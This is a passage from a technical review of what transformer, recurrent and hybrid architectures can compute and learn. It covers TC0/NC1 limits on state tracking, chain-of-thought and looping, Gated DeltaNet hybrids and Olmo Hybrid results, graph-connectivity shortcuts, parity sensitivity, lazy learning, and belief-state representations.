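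Barrington proved in 1986 that any problem in NC1 can be translated, by a very simple procedure, into composing swaps of five objects. If a fixed-depth transformer could play the shell game at every length, TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NC1 and the two classes would be the same. So if the classes differ, no setting of the weights works at every length. The argument needs at least five cups, because TC0 circuits can handle four. They can also handle the two doors whose lock switches at each bell, because the answer depends only on the number of bells. Training can still fail to find a solution to the door problem, as the results on PARITY suggest.

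The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ was apparently still open in early December 2026, although AI had settled several famous problems in complexity theory that autumn. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an internal OpenAI model produced, and none of their titles concerns this question. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. This is indirect evidence, since he doesn't mention TC0 or NC1.

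Separations are hard to prove because the proof has to rule out every possible circuit. Fortnow similarly notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a proof separating P from NP would have to cover every possible set of neural network weights. TC0 and NC1 may be closer to a resolution. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that they could be separated by proving a slightly stronger form of a known lower bound for parity, but for a problem as hard as the shell game.

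Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't imply that transformers fail at any particular length. A million swaps take 20 rounds of merging, so if each round took a few layers, a transformer with fewer than 100 layers could in principle track them all. When a transformer fails on a few dozen swaps, it is probably because training didn't find this method.

### Buying more steps

Designers can add computation without changing the basic transformer layer. They can let the model write intermediate text, give it blank tokens to work with, or run its layers more times on longer inputs.

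Written reasoning steps, or chain-of-thought, make the biggest difference to what a transformer can express. In the shell game, the model can write down the arrangement after each swap, so each pass only has to apply one swap to the previous arrangement. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theorems. The gains are modest when the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input length, but a number proportional to the input length itself is enough for every state-tracking problem with finitely many states. With T steps, a transformer of fixed depth and precision can simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates, in effect by writing the output of one gate per token.

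The drawback is that the model has to produce the tokens one after another. A thousand swaps take about a thousand passes through the whole network, compared with ten rounds for the merging method. Each new token also attends to all the earlier ones, so the total computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

The model also needs information about where each token is in the text. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which one part reads the input and another writes the output, with fixed precision and no information about token positions. Whether such a model accepts an input can depend only on how often each token occurs in it, up to some maximum count, no matter how much the model writes. It therefore can't solve the shell game, where the answer depends on the order of the swaps. Most language models receive information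 about position, so this result doesn't apply to them.

Blank padding tokens are much less powerful. A transformer layer compares pairs of positions, so its work grows as the square of the input length, whereas the number of gates in a TC0 circuit can grow as the cube or any higher power. Padding gives the transformer extra positions for this additional work. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that padded transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if the amount of padding can grow as any power of the input length and the precision grows at least logarithmically. Padding alone is therefore not enough to solve the shell game if TC0 and NC1 differ.

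Padding an input with blank tokens can add a lot of parallel work but no sequential steps, since the model processes all the blanks in one pass. Padding a 100-token input to 10,000 tokens raises the number of pairwise comparisons in each layer from 10,000 to 100 million.

The same theorems limit what width can do. Each position needs a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length to record where it is in the input. Beyond that, making the vectors wider doesn't let a padded transformer solve any new class of problems. Precision matters more. If each number has a fixed number of bits, a padded transformer of fixed depth, however wide, can solve only the problems in AC0, a smaller class that is defined by circuits without majority gates and does not include PARITY.

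Letting depth grow with the input helps a transformer solve the shell game. If every layer had its own weights, longer inputs would need a new, larger model, but a looped transformer can run the same block of layers more times. Svete and colleagues prove that when the number of loops grows as (log n)^d for inputs of length n, padded transformers with growing precision can solve exactly the problems in TCd, the version of TC0 whose circuits have a depth of order (log n)^d. With d = 1, these problems include everything in NC1, and therefore the shell game, as well as deciding whether two points in a graph are connected.

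| Addition | What the model can express | Sequential cost |
|---|---|---|
| T written steps | Any circuit with T gates | T passes, one after another |
| Blank padding | Exactly TC0 | One pass, with more parallel work |
| About log n loops, with padding | Exactly TC1, which contains NC1 | About log n runs of the looped block |
| About (log n)^d loops, with padding | Exactly TCd | About (log n)^d runs of the looped block |

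For long inputs, looping is therefore a much faster way to track state than writing out every step. Written steps are more general, because even (log n)^d loops cover only problems that parallel computers can solve quickly, and some problems probably have no fast parallel method. Written steps also leave a record that people can inspect, although it may not be faithful. A loop does its extra work in activations, which are much harder to read. These theorems cover only what looped models can express, so training may not find the merging method.

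Deployed systems that reason at length and use tools can do more than a single pass allows. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most modern language models use this kind of intermediate reasoning. A model that can run code can write a short program to track the cups and read the result, instead of tracking them itself. Yuan and colleagues attribute low scores on hard mathematics, such as 29.2% for GPT 5.2 Pro on the top tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, to the intrinsic difficulty of discrete reasoning. But the *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems, so the limits on a single pass did not prevent that proof.

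Making a network shallow is therefore a weak way to prevent an ability unless the designer also controls how much the model can write and which tools it can use. Limits on what a model can compute in one pass matter most when it has to answer immediately.

### Recurrent layers that can swap

A recurrent layer suits the shell game because it can store the current arrangement and change it at each swap. Older recurrent networks did this with a nonlinear update, so they had to process a training text one token at a time. Newer linear recurrent layers update their memory by matrix multiplication. A computer can multiply a long series of matrices in pairs, much as it merges swaps, so these layers can process a long text in parallel during training.

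Only some linear recurrent layers can track the cups. Early designs such as S4 and Mamba scale each number in the memory separately, but to exchange two stored values, an update has to mix different parts of the memory. The product of the scaling factors also doesn't depend on their order. Merrill and colleagues cite a proof that these designs are limited to TC0, like transformers.

Gated DeltaNet, or GDN, does this. Each head, one of several copies of the mechanism in a layer, keeps a matrix S as its memory and updates it at each token:

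S_new = α S_old (I − 2β k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The key k is a vector of length 1 that determines where to write, and v is the value to store there. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the token. α makes old contents fade, and β determines what happens to the content already stored under k. If β is one half, the update erases the old content before writing the new value. As β approaches 1, the update reverses the sign of the old content.

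That reversal is what makes a swap possible. Take k = (1, −1)/√2, let α and β be 1, and write nothing new. Then

k kᵀ = ½ [1 −1; −1 1]

I − 2k kᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. Multiplying (a, b) by the second matrix gives (b, a), so the update exchanges the two coordinates. In the original version of GDN, without the factor of 2, the same setting gives

I − k kᵀ = ½ [1 1; 1 1]

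This turns (a, b) into two copies of the average (a + b)/2, so the layer can no longer tell which value was where.

The swap reverses the sign of the difference between the two coordinates, so its matrix has an eigenvalue of −1. The original version of GDN allows no negative eigenvalues. With five coordinates, one for each cup, a key with 1/√2 in one position, −1/√2 in another and zeros elsewhere swaps those two cups. Ten such keys cover every possible swap.

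In practice α and β only approach 1, so the swaps are slightly imperfect. If β is 0.99 and α is 1, each swap of the same two coordinates shrinks their difference by 2%, and after 128 swaps about 7.5% of it remains. Rounding errors can also build up. When Merrill and colleagues generated text with their trained model, scores dropped sharply under some software settings. Storing the recurrent memory with 32 bits per number recovered similar scores, which supports their suspicion that small errors were compounding from token to token.

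### Where fixed memory fails

Recurrent layers have the opposite weakness to transformers, in that their memory is limited. Suppose an input gives m random bits and then a position, and the model must output the bit at that position. By the end of the list, the memory must be in a different state for each of the 2^m possible lists, because any two lists differ at some position, and that position could be the one requested. A memory of B bits has only 2^B states, so it fails on some lists when m exceeds B. Attention avoids this limit by keeping vectors for every earlier token. If the position came before the list, a recurrent layer would have to store only that position.

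In Merrill and colleagues' model, a recurrent layer stores 552,960 numbers in about 1 megabyte. An attention layer that shares its keys and values between heads, a common way of saving memory, needs about 128 megabytes for 32,000 tokens. Their smaller memory makes recurrent layers attractive for long texts, but it also means they can't keep everything.

The counting limit is high, since the layer's memory is nearly 9 million bits. Interference probably becomes a problem much sooner. Each head in that model has 96-dimensional keys, so values stored under more than 96 keys start to interfere with one another, like features in superposition.

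### Combining the two kinds of layer

A hybrid model uses both recurrent layers and attention. Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI prove that such a model can solve a problem, called state-based recall, that neither kind of layer can solve alone. The input contains a list of bits, five pointers to positions in the list, and a series of swaps that rearrange the pointers. The model has to output the bit that the first pointer refers to after all the swaps. A program does something similar when it swaps the values of several variables and then uses one of them to look up an entry in a list.

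A hybrid can solve this in two ways. Its recurrent layers can track the pointers, and attention can then look up the right bit. Or attention can first fetch all five bits, and the recurrent layers can then apply the swaps to the bits instead of the pointers. Either way, the model needs only one change from one kind of layer to the other. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer can't solve the problem at every length, because it would have to track the swaps. A recurrent model can't either, whether or not TC0 and NC1 differ, because its fixed memory can't hold an arbitrarily long list.

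The result extends to all of NC1 if the hybrid has enough padding. Attention can then translate any NC1 problem into a series of swaps, as Barrington's theorem allows, and the recurrent layers can carry out the swaps. A padded hybrid can therefore evaluate a logical formula of any length, such as a nested combination of ANDs and ORs, which a padded transformer can't do if the classes differ. Whether a hybrid can do this without padding is an open question.

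Merrill and colleagues trained small models on short pieces of code to test these predictions. The results for the hardest versions, with 128 swaps, 128 bits or both, were as follows.

| Task | Guessing | Transformer | GDN only | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 20% | Large drop | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | 36% |
| Recall | 50% | Nearly perfect | 68% | Perfect | Perfect |
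| State-based recall | 50% | Large drop | Large drop | Nearly perfect | 57% |

A purely recurrent model without negative eigenvalues scored 22% on state tracking, which is close to guessing. This is good evidence that the swap mechanism matters and that models can learn it through training. But in the two tasks that involved swaps, the training data included checks that revealed the state partway through, which ordinary text rarely provides. The transformer's failure is also weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks, because merging 128 swaps takes only seven rounds.

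### Olmo Hybrid at seven billion parameters

Olmo Hybrid 7B is a language model that closely follows Olmo 3 7B, an earlier transformer from the same institute. In Olmo 3, three-quarters of the layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with GDN layers and keeps full attention in every fourth layer. It has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3, and both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

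During this training, Olmo Hybrid reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 on the MMLU exams with 49% fewer tokens, and the same prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. The table compares the two models after further training on selected data and long documents. Merrill and colleagues kept the tests marked "held out" separate from the development of Olmo 3.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
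| Mathematics | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Science questions, multiple choice | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Other questions, multiple choice | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| General question answering | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| MMLU Pro (held out) | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| BBH, varied reasoning (held out) | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| LBPP, code (held out) | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (held out) | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.2 |
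| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 85.0 |

Olmo Hybrid's largest gain over Olmo 3 is on RULER, which tests how well models find and use information in long texts, but the architecture probably accounts for less than half of it. Olmo 3 was adapted to long texts with a method called YaRN, and the released Olmo Hybrid with a newer one called DroPE. When both models use YaRN, Olmo 3 scores 70.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo Hybrid scores 76.9, so the gain falls from 14.1 points to 6.0. Both models also have full attention in a quarter of their layers, and the recurrent layers replaced layers whose attention reached back only 4,096 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that recurrent layers beat full attention at recall.

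The gains don't fit the theory especially well. Following a program's variables is the clearest use for state-based recall, but the main code score rose by only 1.5 points and the held-out code score fell by 0.9. Scores on MMLU Pro and science questions, which depend heavily on knowledge, rose by about 4 points.

Further training to make the models reason and follow instructions also gave mixed results. Afterwards, Olmo Hybrid was 4.5 points ahead on MMLU but 12 points behind on BBH, and it scored 10.1 against 23.5 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Merrill and colleagues reused a training recipe from Olmo 3, and their results were sensitive to software settings, so the lower scores may not be due to the architecture.

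### Whether expressivity explains the gains

Merrill and colleagues defend what they call the expressivity thesis, that an architecture should be able to represent as many realistic problems as possible while remaining trainable and scalable. Greater capacity can make it harder to learn from few examples, but they argue that deep learning's built-in preference for simple solutions keeps a flexible model from overfitting. They accept that an architecture able to represent every problem that ordinary computers solve efficiently probably couldn't be trained in parallel on long texts, so designers have to trade expressivity against parallelism.

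It isn't obvious why tracking swaps should help a model answer exam questions. The proposed explanation treats language modelling as a huge number of separate tasks, some much more common than others. A model learns a task once it has seen enough relevant examples, and each task takes up some of its parameters. If the architecture can express a task, a small part of the network can solve it in general. Otherwise, the model must approximate it with something like a lookup table of common cases, which takes more examples and perhaps more parameters. A more expressive architecture relies less on such tables, so it has room to learn unrelated tasks sooner.

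This predicts that expressivity lowers the whole curve of loss against data without changing how steeply it falls. To test the prediction, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, GDN models and hybrids with between 60 million and 1 billion parameters on the same data, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% confidence interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). Loss falls so slowly with more data that this 12% difference is worth a lot. The hybrid needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens to bring the last term of the formula down to the same value.

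The evidence is weaker without the fixed exponents, because the intervals for the individual coefficients become wide and mostly overlap. For a training budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the projected advantage in loss is 0.042, with an interval from a disadvantage of 0.06 to an advantage of 0.14.

The explanation also requires that there be many tasks a transformer cannot express. Merrill and colleagues found that their data best fit a version in which inexpressible tasks need more examples but no more parameters, and the model eventually learns them as well as the others. If each such task needs 100 times as many examples, the measured difference in B would require about 8% of all tasks in the training text to be inexpressible for the transformer, even if the hybrid could express every one. If each needs only 10 times as many, the share rises to about 20%. Nobody has measured the real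 share, but problems like the shell game seem unlikely to be that common in ordinary text.

Several other differences could explain the results at 7 billion parameters. After the main training run, Olmo Hybrid used a slightly different selection of data, doubled the batch size and merged two separately trained versions. These changes can't explain the 49% saving, which came before them, but smaller changes to the settings of the main run might have contributed to it. Merrill and colleagues also mention that the hybrid may have trained more stably. The smaller scaling experiments avoid most of these problems because their models shared the same data and training settings.

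Two comparisons from those experiments give conflicting evidence about the role of expressivity. Hybrids built with Mamba2 layers, whose expressivity is limited to TC0, did worse than hybrids with GDN at every size. At 1 billion parameters, their average prediction error on benchmark answers was 0.698 bits per byte, compared with 0.669 for the GDN hybrid and 0.682 for the transformer. But a GDN hybrid without negative eigenvalues, the feature that made the difference in the synthetic tests, had an error of 0.667, slightly lower than the version that can track swaps. The ability to track swaps is therefore probably not the main reason that hybrids learn from less data. GDN without negative eigenvalues might still express some other problems that transformers can't, but this is an open question.

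## Why training misses solutions the architecture allows

When a transformer fails at a task, the architecture may be unable to express a solution, or training may have missed it. Training was the cause in the retrieval experiments, where changing the contrastive loss largely solved the problem. For transformers it is usually hard to tell which is the cause, because nobody knows exactly what a model of a given size can express, though graph connectivity is an exception.

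### How far two layers can reach

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. The graph connectivity task is to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path of links connects them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this task for a simplified transformer, in which each attention layer appends its output to the running vector instead of adding it.

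Every node starts with a list of the nodes within one step of it, including itself. In the first layer, attention with the simplest weights scores two nodes based on how many entries their lists share. Two nodes can share an entry only if they are at most two steps apart. Each node then adds up the lists of the nodes it matches, which extend one step further, so its new list covers everything within three steps. In the second layer, these lists can overlap for nodes up to six steps apart, and adding them extends the reach to nine. Each layer triples the distance, so L layers cover paths of length up to 3^L.

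Let A be the matrix of links between nodes, with ones on the diagonal. The entry of A^k for two nodes is positive exactly when they are within k steps of each other. Each layer multiplies three copies of its input together, so the first layer turns A into A³ and the second turns A³ into A⁹.

Ye and colleagues also prove that 3^L is the limit, but only for models with no negative weights. Every such model fails on some graph with a path of length 3^L + 1. Negative weights might allow longer paths, but two- and three-layer models trained without this restriction were at least 99% accurate only on connected pairs up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively, and were unreliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit of 9.

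### A shortcut based on counting links

Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes and an 8% chance of a link between any two nodes. On new graphs of the same kind, the models nearly always got every pair of nodes right. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, they almost never did, even though the ends of each chain are only nine steps apart. A wide search over training settings didn't help.

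The models did just as badly on graphs made of two separate ten-node cliques, groups in which every node links to every other. Every connected pair in these graphs has a direct link, so a model could copy the answer from its input, and distance can't explain the failure.

The explanation is a shortcut that works on random graphs. Most links in such a graph usually belong to one large connected part, so two nodes with many links each are probably both in it. A model can therefore do well by counting links. In a graph made of two separate cliques, every node has many links, so the shortcut leads the model to predict, wrongly, that nodes in different cliques are connected.

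The simplified transformer makes it possible to separate this shortcut from the correct method. Relabelling the nodes should not affect which ones are connected, and training quickly brings the weights close to respecting this symmetry. For nonnegative weights, Ye and colleagues prove that exact symmetry leaves only two components in each layer. One is built from the identity matrix I, and the other from J, a matrix filled with ones. If x and y are the lists of two nodes, written as rows of zeros and ones, then

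x I yᵀ = the number of entries the lists share

x J yᵀ = (entries in x) × (entries in y)

The part built from I, called the algorithmic channel, follows paths, while the part built from J, called the heuristic channel, only multiplies counts. For two nodes in different ten-node cliques, the lists have ten entries each and none in common, so the algorithmic score is 0 and the heuristic score is 10 × 10 = 100. For two chain ends, the heuristic score is 4 whether or not they belong to the same chain.

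Early in training both channels grow, because both help with easy pairs. In a one-layer experiment this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that the outcome depends on the data. Graphs with separate parts weaken the heuristic, because it gives positive scores to pairs that no path connects. Connected pairs beyond the model's reach strengthen it. The algorithmic channel scores these pairs zero whatever its weights are, so only a stronger heuristic can reduce the error on them. The stronger heuristic then makes wrong some answers that the algorithmic channel could have got right on other graphs.

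Ye and colleagues prove that the heuristic weights end at exactly zero if, when training converges, the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward from connected pairs. This condition depends on the final weights as well as the data, so a designer can't check it before training. The proof also assumes nonnegative, symmetric weights and a modified loss. Experiments that change the data give stronger evidence that it determines the outcome.

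### Matching the data to the model

The remedy is to train only on graphs whose longest shortest path is no longer than the model can handle. In a one-layer simplified transformer trained on eight-node graphs, this raised the algorithmic channel's share of the squared weights to nearly 100% and kept the heuristic from growing. A standard two-layer transformer trained on 20-node graphs with no shortest path longer than 9 succeeded on the two chains, where the same architecture had failed after training on unrestricted graphs. It also did better on the two cliques.

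Training graphs that are too easy also cause failures. A one-layer model can reach three steps, but when trained on graphs with paths of at most two steps, it learned to handle two steps and not three. When trained on paths of up to four steps, it used the heuristic instead. A few examples with paths too long for the model do little harm, since models still got the two chains right as long as the algorithmic channel held more than about 90% of the squared weights.

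Ye and colleagues found that deeper models failed on the chains too, so adding layers was not a substitute for filtering the data. This is a problem for their main explanation, that models are misled by training examples beyond their reach. A three-layer model can reach 27 steps, and no path in a 20-node graph needs more than 19, so these models had no out-of-reach examples. A shortage of examples near the limit could explain the failure, as it did in the one-layer tests.

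The remedy has drawbacks too. Without the heuristic, a two-layer model cannot recognise that nodes ten steps apart are connected, so it may do worse on random graphs that contain such pairs. The designer also has to know the model's limit and measure how hard each example is, and nobody can do either with this precision for ordinary text.

### Functions that depend on every symbol

Parity, the odd-or-even function from the door task with bells, is hard to learn for a different reason. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity at every length, and constructs a four-layer transformer that does so with ordinary softmax attention. Large models have many more layers than that, so a lack of depth can't explain why they struggle with parity.

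The explanation involves sensitivity, the number of positions in an input where changing the symbol would change the answer. For strings of 25 zeros and ones, the average sensitivity is 25 for parity, about 4 for identifying the more common symbol, and 1 for reporting the first symbol.

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) showed why transformers have trouble with highly sensitive functions. When attention averages over n symbols, changing one of them typically moves the average by about 1/n. To reverse the answer, the network has to amplify this small change. Layer normalisation, which divides an activation vector by its standard deviation, can do this if the standard deviation is close to zero. But a slight change in the weights moves the standard deviation away from zero, which removes most of the amplification.

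They measured this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the weights. For a function with outputs of 1 and −1 and average sensitivity s, they proved that on very long inputs

sharpness ≥ s/n − (a term that is tiny in wide networks)

even when the change to the weights is arbitrarily small. For parity s/n is 1, and for majority it shrinks towards zero as inputs get longer.

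In their experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 symbols, sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity. For majority and two other functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In the runs that learned parity on 25 symbols, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. Transformers can therefore learn parity on short inputs, but the solution becomes more fragile as inputs get longer.

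Writing intermediate steps removes the problem. If the model writes down the running parity after each symbol, each step depends on only two symbols. Sharpness stayed low with this method even for inputs of about 300 symbols. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) cites this result to explain why chain-of-thought helps with parity even though a single pass can express the answer. Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers only very long inputs and transformers in which every position can attend to every other. It also describes only the solutions, not how training proceeds.

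Before training, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some inputs with zero sensitivity, according to the June 2026 theorem in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. With L layers of width D, the number of such inputs of length N is at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

once N is large enough. Parity has none, so the weights that compute it at every length with a fixed margin take up zero volume in the space of all weights. With 32 layers of width 4,096, the bound is about N^59. There are only 2^N strings of N zeros and ones, so the bound can't hold for inputs shorter than about 535 symbols.

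Training can succeed even when the exact solutions have zero volume. Suppose a model has a single weight w and has to learn y = 2x. Only w = 2 is exactly right, which is a zero share of the possible values, but gradient descent converges to it. The paper's case for trained transformers relies on a comparison with Bayesian inference, which can never assign probability to a region that started with none, but the paper acknowledges that training isn't exactly Bayesian. The theorem also applies to reporting the first symbol, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths.

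The paper's experiments are more persuasive about trained models. After training, transformers had the correct pattern of sensitivities for majority and the first symbol, but not for parity. Together with Hahn and Rofin's results, this suggests a transformer may learn parity at the lengths it trains on, but small errors in its weights will make it fail on much longer inputs. More training is unlikely to fix this. A designer who needs such a function would do better to let the model write out its steps or to use a recurrent network. Hahn and Rofin note that older recurrent networks learn parity easily and generalize to longer inputs.

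### Learning without new features

A network can also fit its training data while barely changing its internal representations, which researchers call lazy learning. In rich learning, the representations change to suit the task. Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks*, describe how the strength of the initial weights affects which occurs. Strong random weights already produce a large variety of features, so the network can solve many tasks by adjusting only how its output layer combines them. When the initial weights are weak, more of the features have to form during training.

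In a very wide network, the scale of the output weights has a similar effect. Suppose a hidden layer has 10,000 neurons and each output weight is about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, roughly the usual choice. To change the output by 1, each neuron's activation needs to shift by only 0.01 in the helpful direction, because 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. With a million neurons the shift is 0.001, and it approaches zero as the width goes to infinity. So the output can change as much as the task requires while the hidden features stay as they were at random initialisation.

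Because the weights hardly move, a linear approximation around their starting values θ₀ stays accurate:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) works as a fixed list of features of the input x, and training only sets the weight of each feature. This amounts to kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that when this measure suits the task badly, a network that learns features can need far fewer examples than kernel regression.

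Infinitely wide networks can still learn features. In a network with n neurons, if the output weights are about 1/n instead of 1/√n, each neuron has to shift by about 1 to change the output by 1, at any width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that within a broad family of scaling rules, every infinite-width limit in which training is stable and has any effect either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The standard rule leads to a fixed kernel. They computed both limits for Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors. With the fixed kernel, the vectors for US cities and states stayed essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit the two groups separated.

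The scale of a small network's output can also affect which solution training finds. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and clustered around the three target directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. The architecture could express the three features in both cases, but training found them only with the smaller multiplier.

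Each hidden activation in a lazy network stays close to its initial value during training, and whether the network still learns features depends partly on the definition. Simon and colleagues require at least that a network's hidden activations on a given input change during training. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that tiny changes across infinitely many neurons together amount to feature learning, and proposes a definition under which features evolve even in the lazy limit.

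So low training error is poor evidence that a network has built the representation its designers had in mind. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, meaning training it further on a narrower set of data, is close to the lazy regime. If so, designers who adapt an existing model this way mostly change how it uses features it already has.

### How many examples a solution needs

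Theorists want to turn a proof that a solution exists into a guarantee that training can find it. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (July 2026) attempts part of this for tasks that can be written in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting and comparing. Every C-RASP program corresponds to a transformer, and a short program needs only a narrow one. The paper examines how many examples a larger transformer needs to learn what the narrow one computes.

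The learning method draws all the weights at random, checks them against the training data, and repeats until every example fits. Suppose a fraction p of the possible weight settings is correct. A setting with an error rate above ε fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, or about e^(−εN). Once N is well above log(1/p)/ε, settings that fit the data despite an error rate above ε are much rarer than correct ones, so a setting that fits probably has an error rate of at most ε.

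To estimate p, the paper counts the weights in the larger transformer that must take particular values for it to contain a working copy of the narrow one. The other weights can take any value. If M weights are constrained and each has Q possible values, p is at least Q^(−M), and about M log Q / ε examples are enough. For a fixed program, M grows in proportion to L × d in a transformer with L layers of width d, whereas the total number of weights grows in proportion to L × d².

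This is an improvement, but the numbers are still enormous. One of the paper's examples is a program that checks whether brackets are balanced, which transformers learn easily. For seven layers of width 1,000 and 16-bit weights, the formula requires more than 700 million examples to guarantee an error below 1%, even with its unspecified constant set to zero. The bound also doesn't account for computation. The number of guesses the method might need has over three million digits, so the result doesn't show that the program is learnable in practice. The paper reports no experiments.

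Proofs about gradient descent itself exist for simpler targets. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent recovers targets that average the inputs at certain positions and then apply a single layer of weights. The excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T training steps. The proof assumes unlimited random data and attention that depends only on position, so it doesn't cover tasks like graph connectivity, where the right nodes to attend to depend on the graph.

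## Which representation training picks when several would do

When training finds a solution that works, many different internal states could support the same answers. The theorems about what a capable agent must know don't determine which of these states training picks. For networks that predict sequences, researchers can now partly predict the choice from the data.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

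Suppose a source prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle. Someone who starts watching at an unknown moment has to work out from the symbols which state the source is in. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this example to explain what next-token prediction requires. The best possible predictor holds a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every symbol x:

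new belief = b T_x / (the sum of the entries of b T_x)

Here b is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. The entry of the matrix T_x in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i prints x and moves to state j.

A watcher who has seen 01 knows that the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. A watcher who has seen 10 can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random bit, so 0 and 1 are equally likely for them too. But if the next symbol is 0, the first watcher knows that another 0 will follow, and the second knows that a 1 will follow. Storing only the next-token prediction would make later predictions worse, so a recurrent network's memory must hold everything about the past that helps predict the future. It is less clear whether a transformer must do the same, because it can look back at the earlier tokens.

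A belief about which of three states a process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols, for which the possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. They then fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared in a plane. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fitting alone had not produced the fractal.

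Another process prints two random bits and then a third that shows whether the first two differ. Observing its output can lead to 36 distinct beliefs about its state, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The trained transformer's layers together represented all of these beliefs linearly, though no single layer did. Distances between the representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31).

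The theory predicts which beliefs the network has to distinguish, but not that it will lay them out linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the same task perfectly without a linear layout, so the task doesn't require the linear layout that training happened to produce.

### Five hidden factors in about ten dimensions

The 2024 paper suggested that a model with the lowest possible loss needs about as many dimensions as there are states in the smallest process that could generate its data. That would be a very large number, since each independent part of the world multiplies the number of states. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) shows that far fewer dimensions can be enough.

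The experiment used five small processes running side by side, three of them versions of Mess3. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, but a belief about that state varies in only two dimensions because it must meet a normalising condition, such as probabilities summing to one. At every step, three of the processes each produce one of three symbols, and the other two each produce one of four. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations became a single token with an arbitrary number, so nothing in a token revealed that it had parts.

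A joint belief about all five processes has 3⁵ = 243 entries and varies in 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs, one for each process, need only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. This is called a factored representation. Both representations allow perfect prediction here.

The main model was a four-layer transformer of width 120. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in its activations, but after training, 11 were enough. By the same measure, separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions and the joint belief 135. A layer of width 120 can't hold 135 dimensions, so this run alone can't show that training favors the separate form. But models of width 480, which could easily have held the joint form, also learned the separate one.

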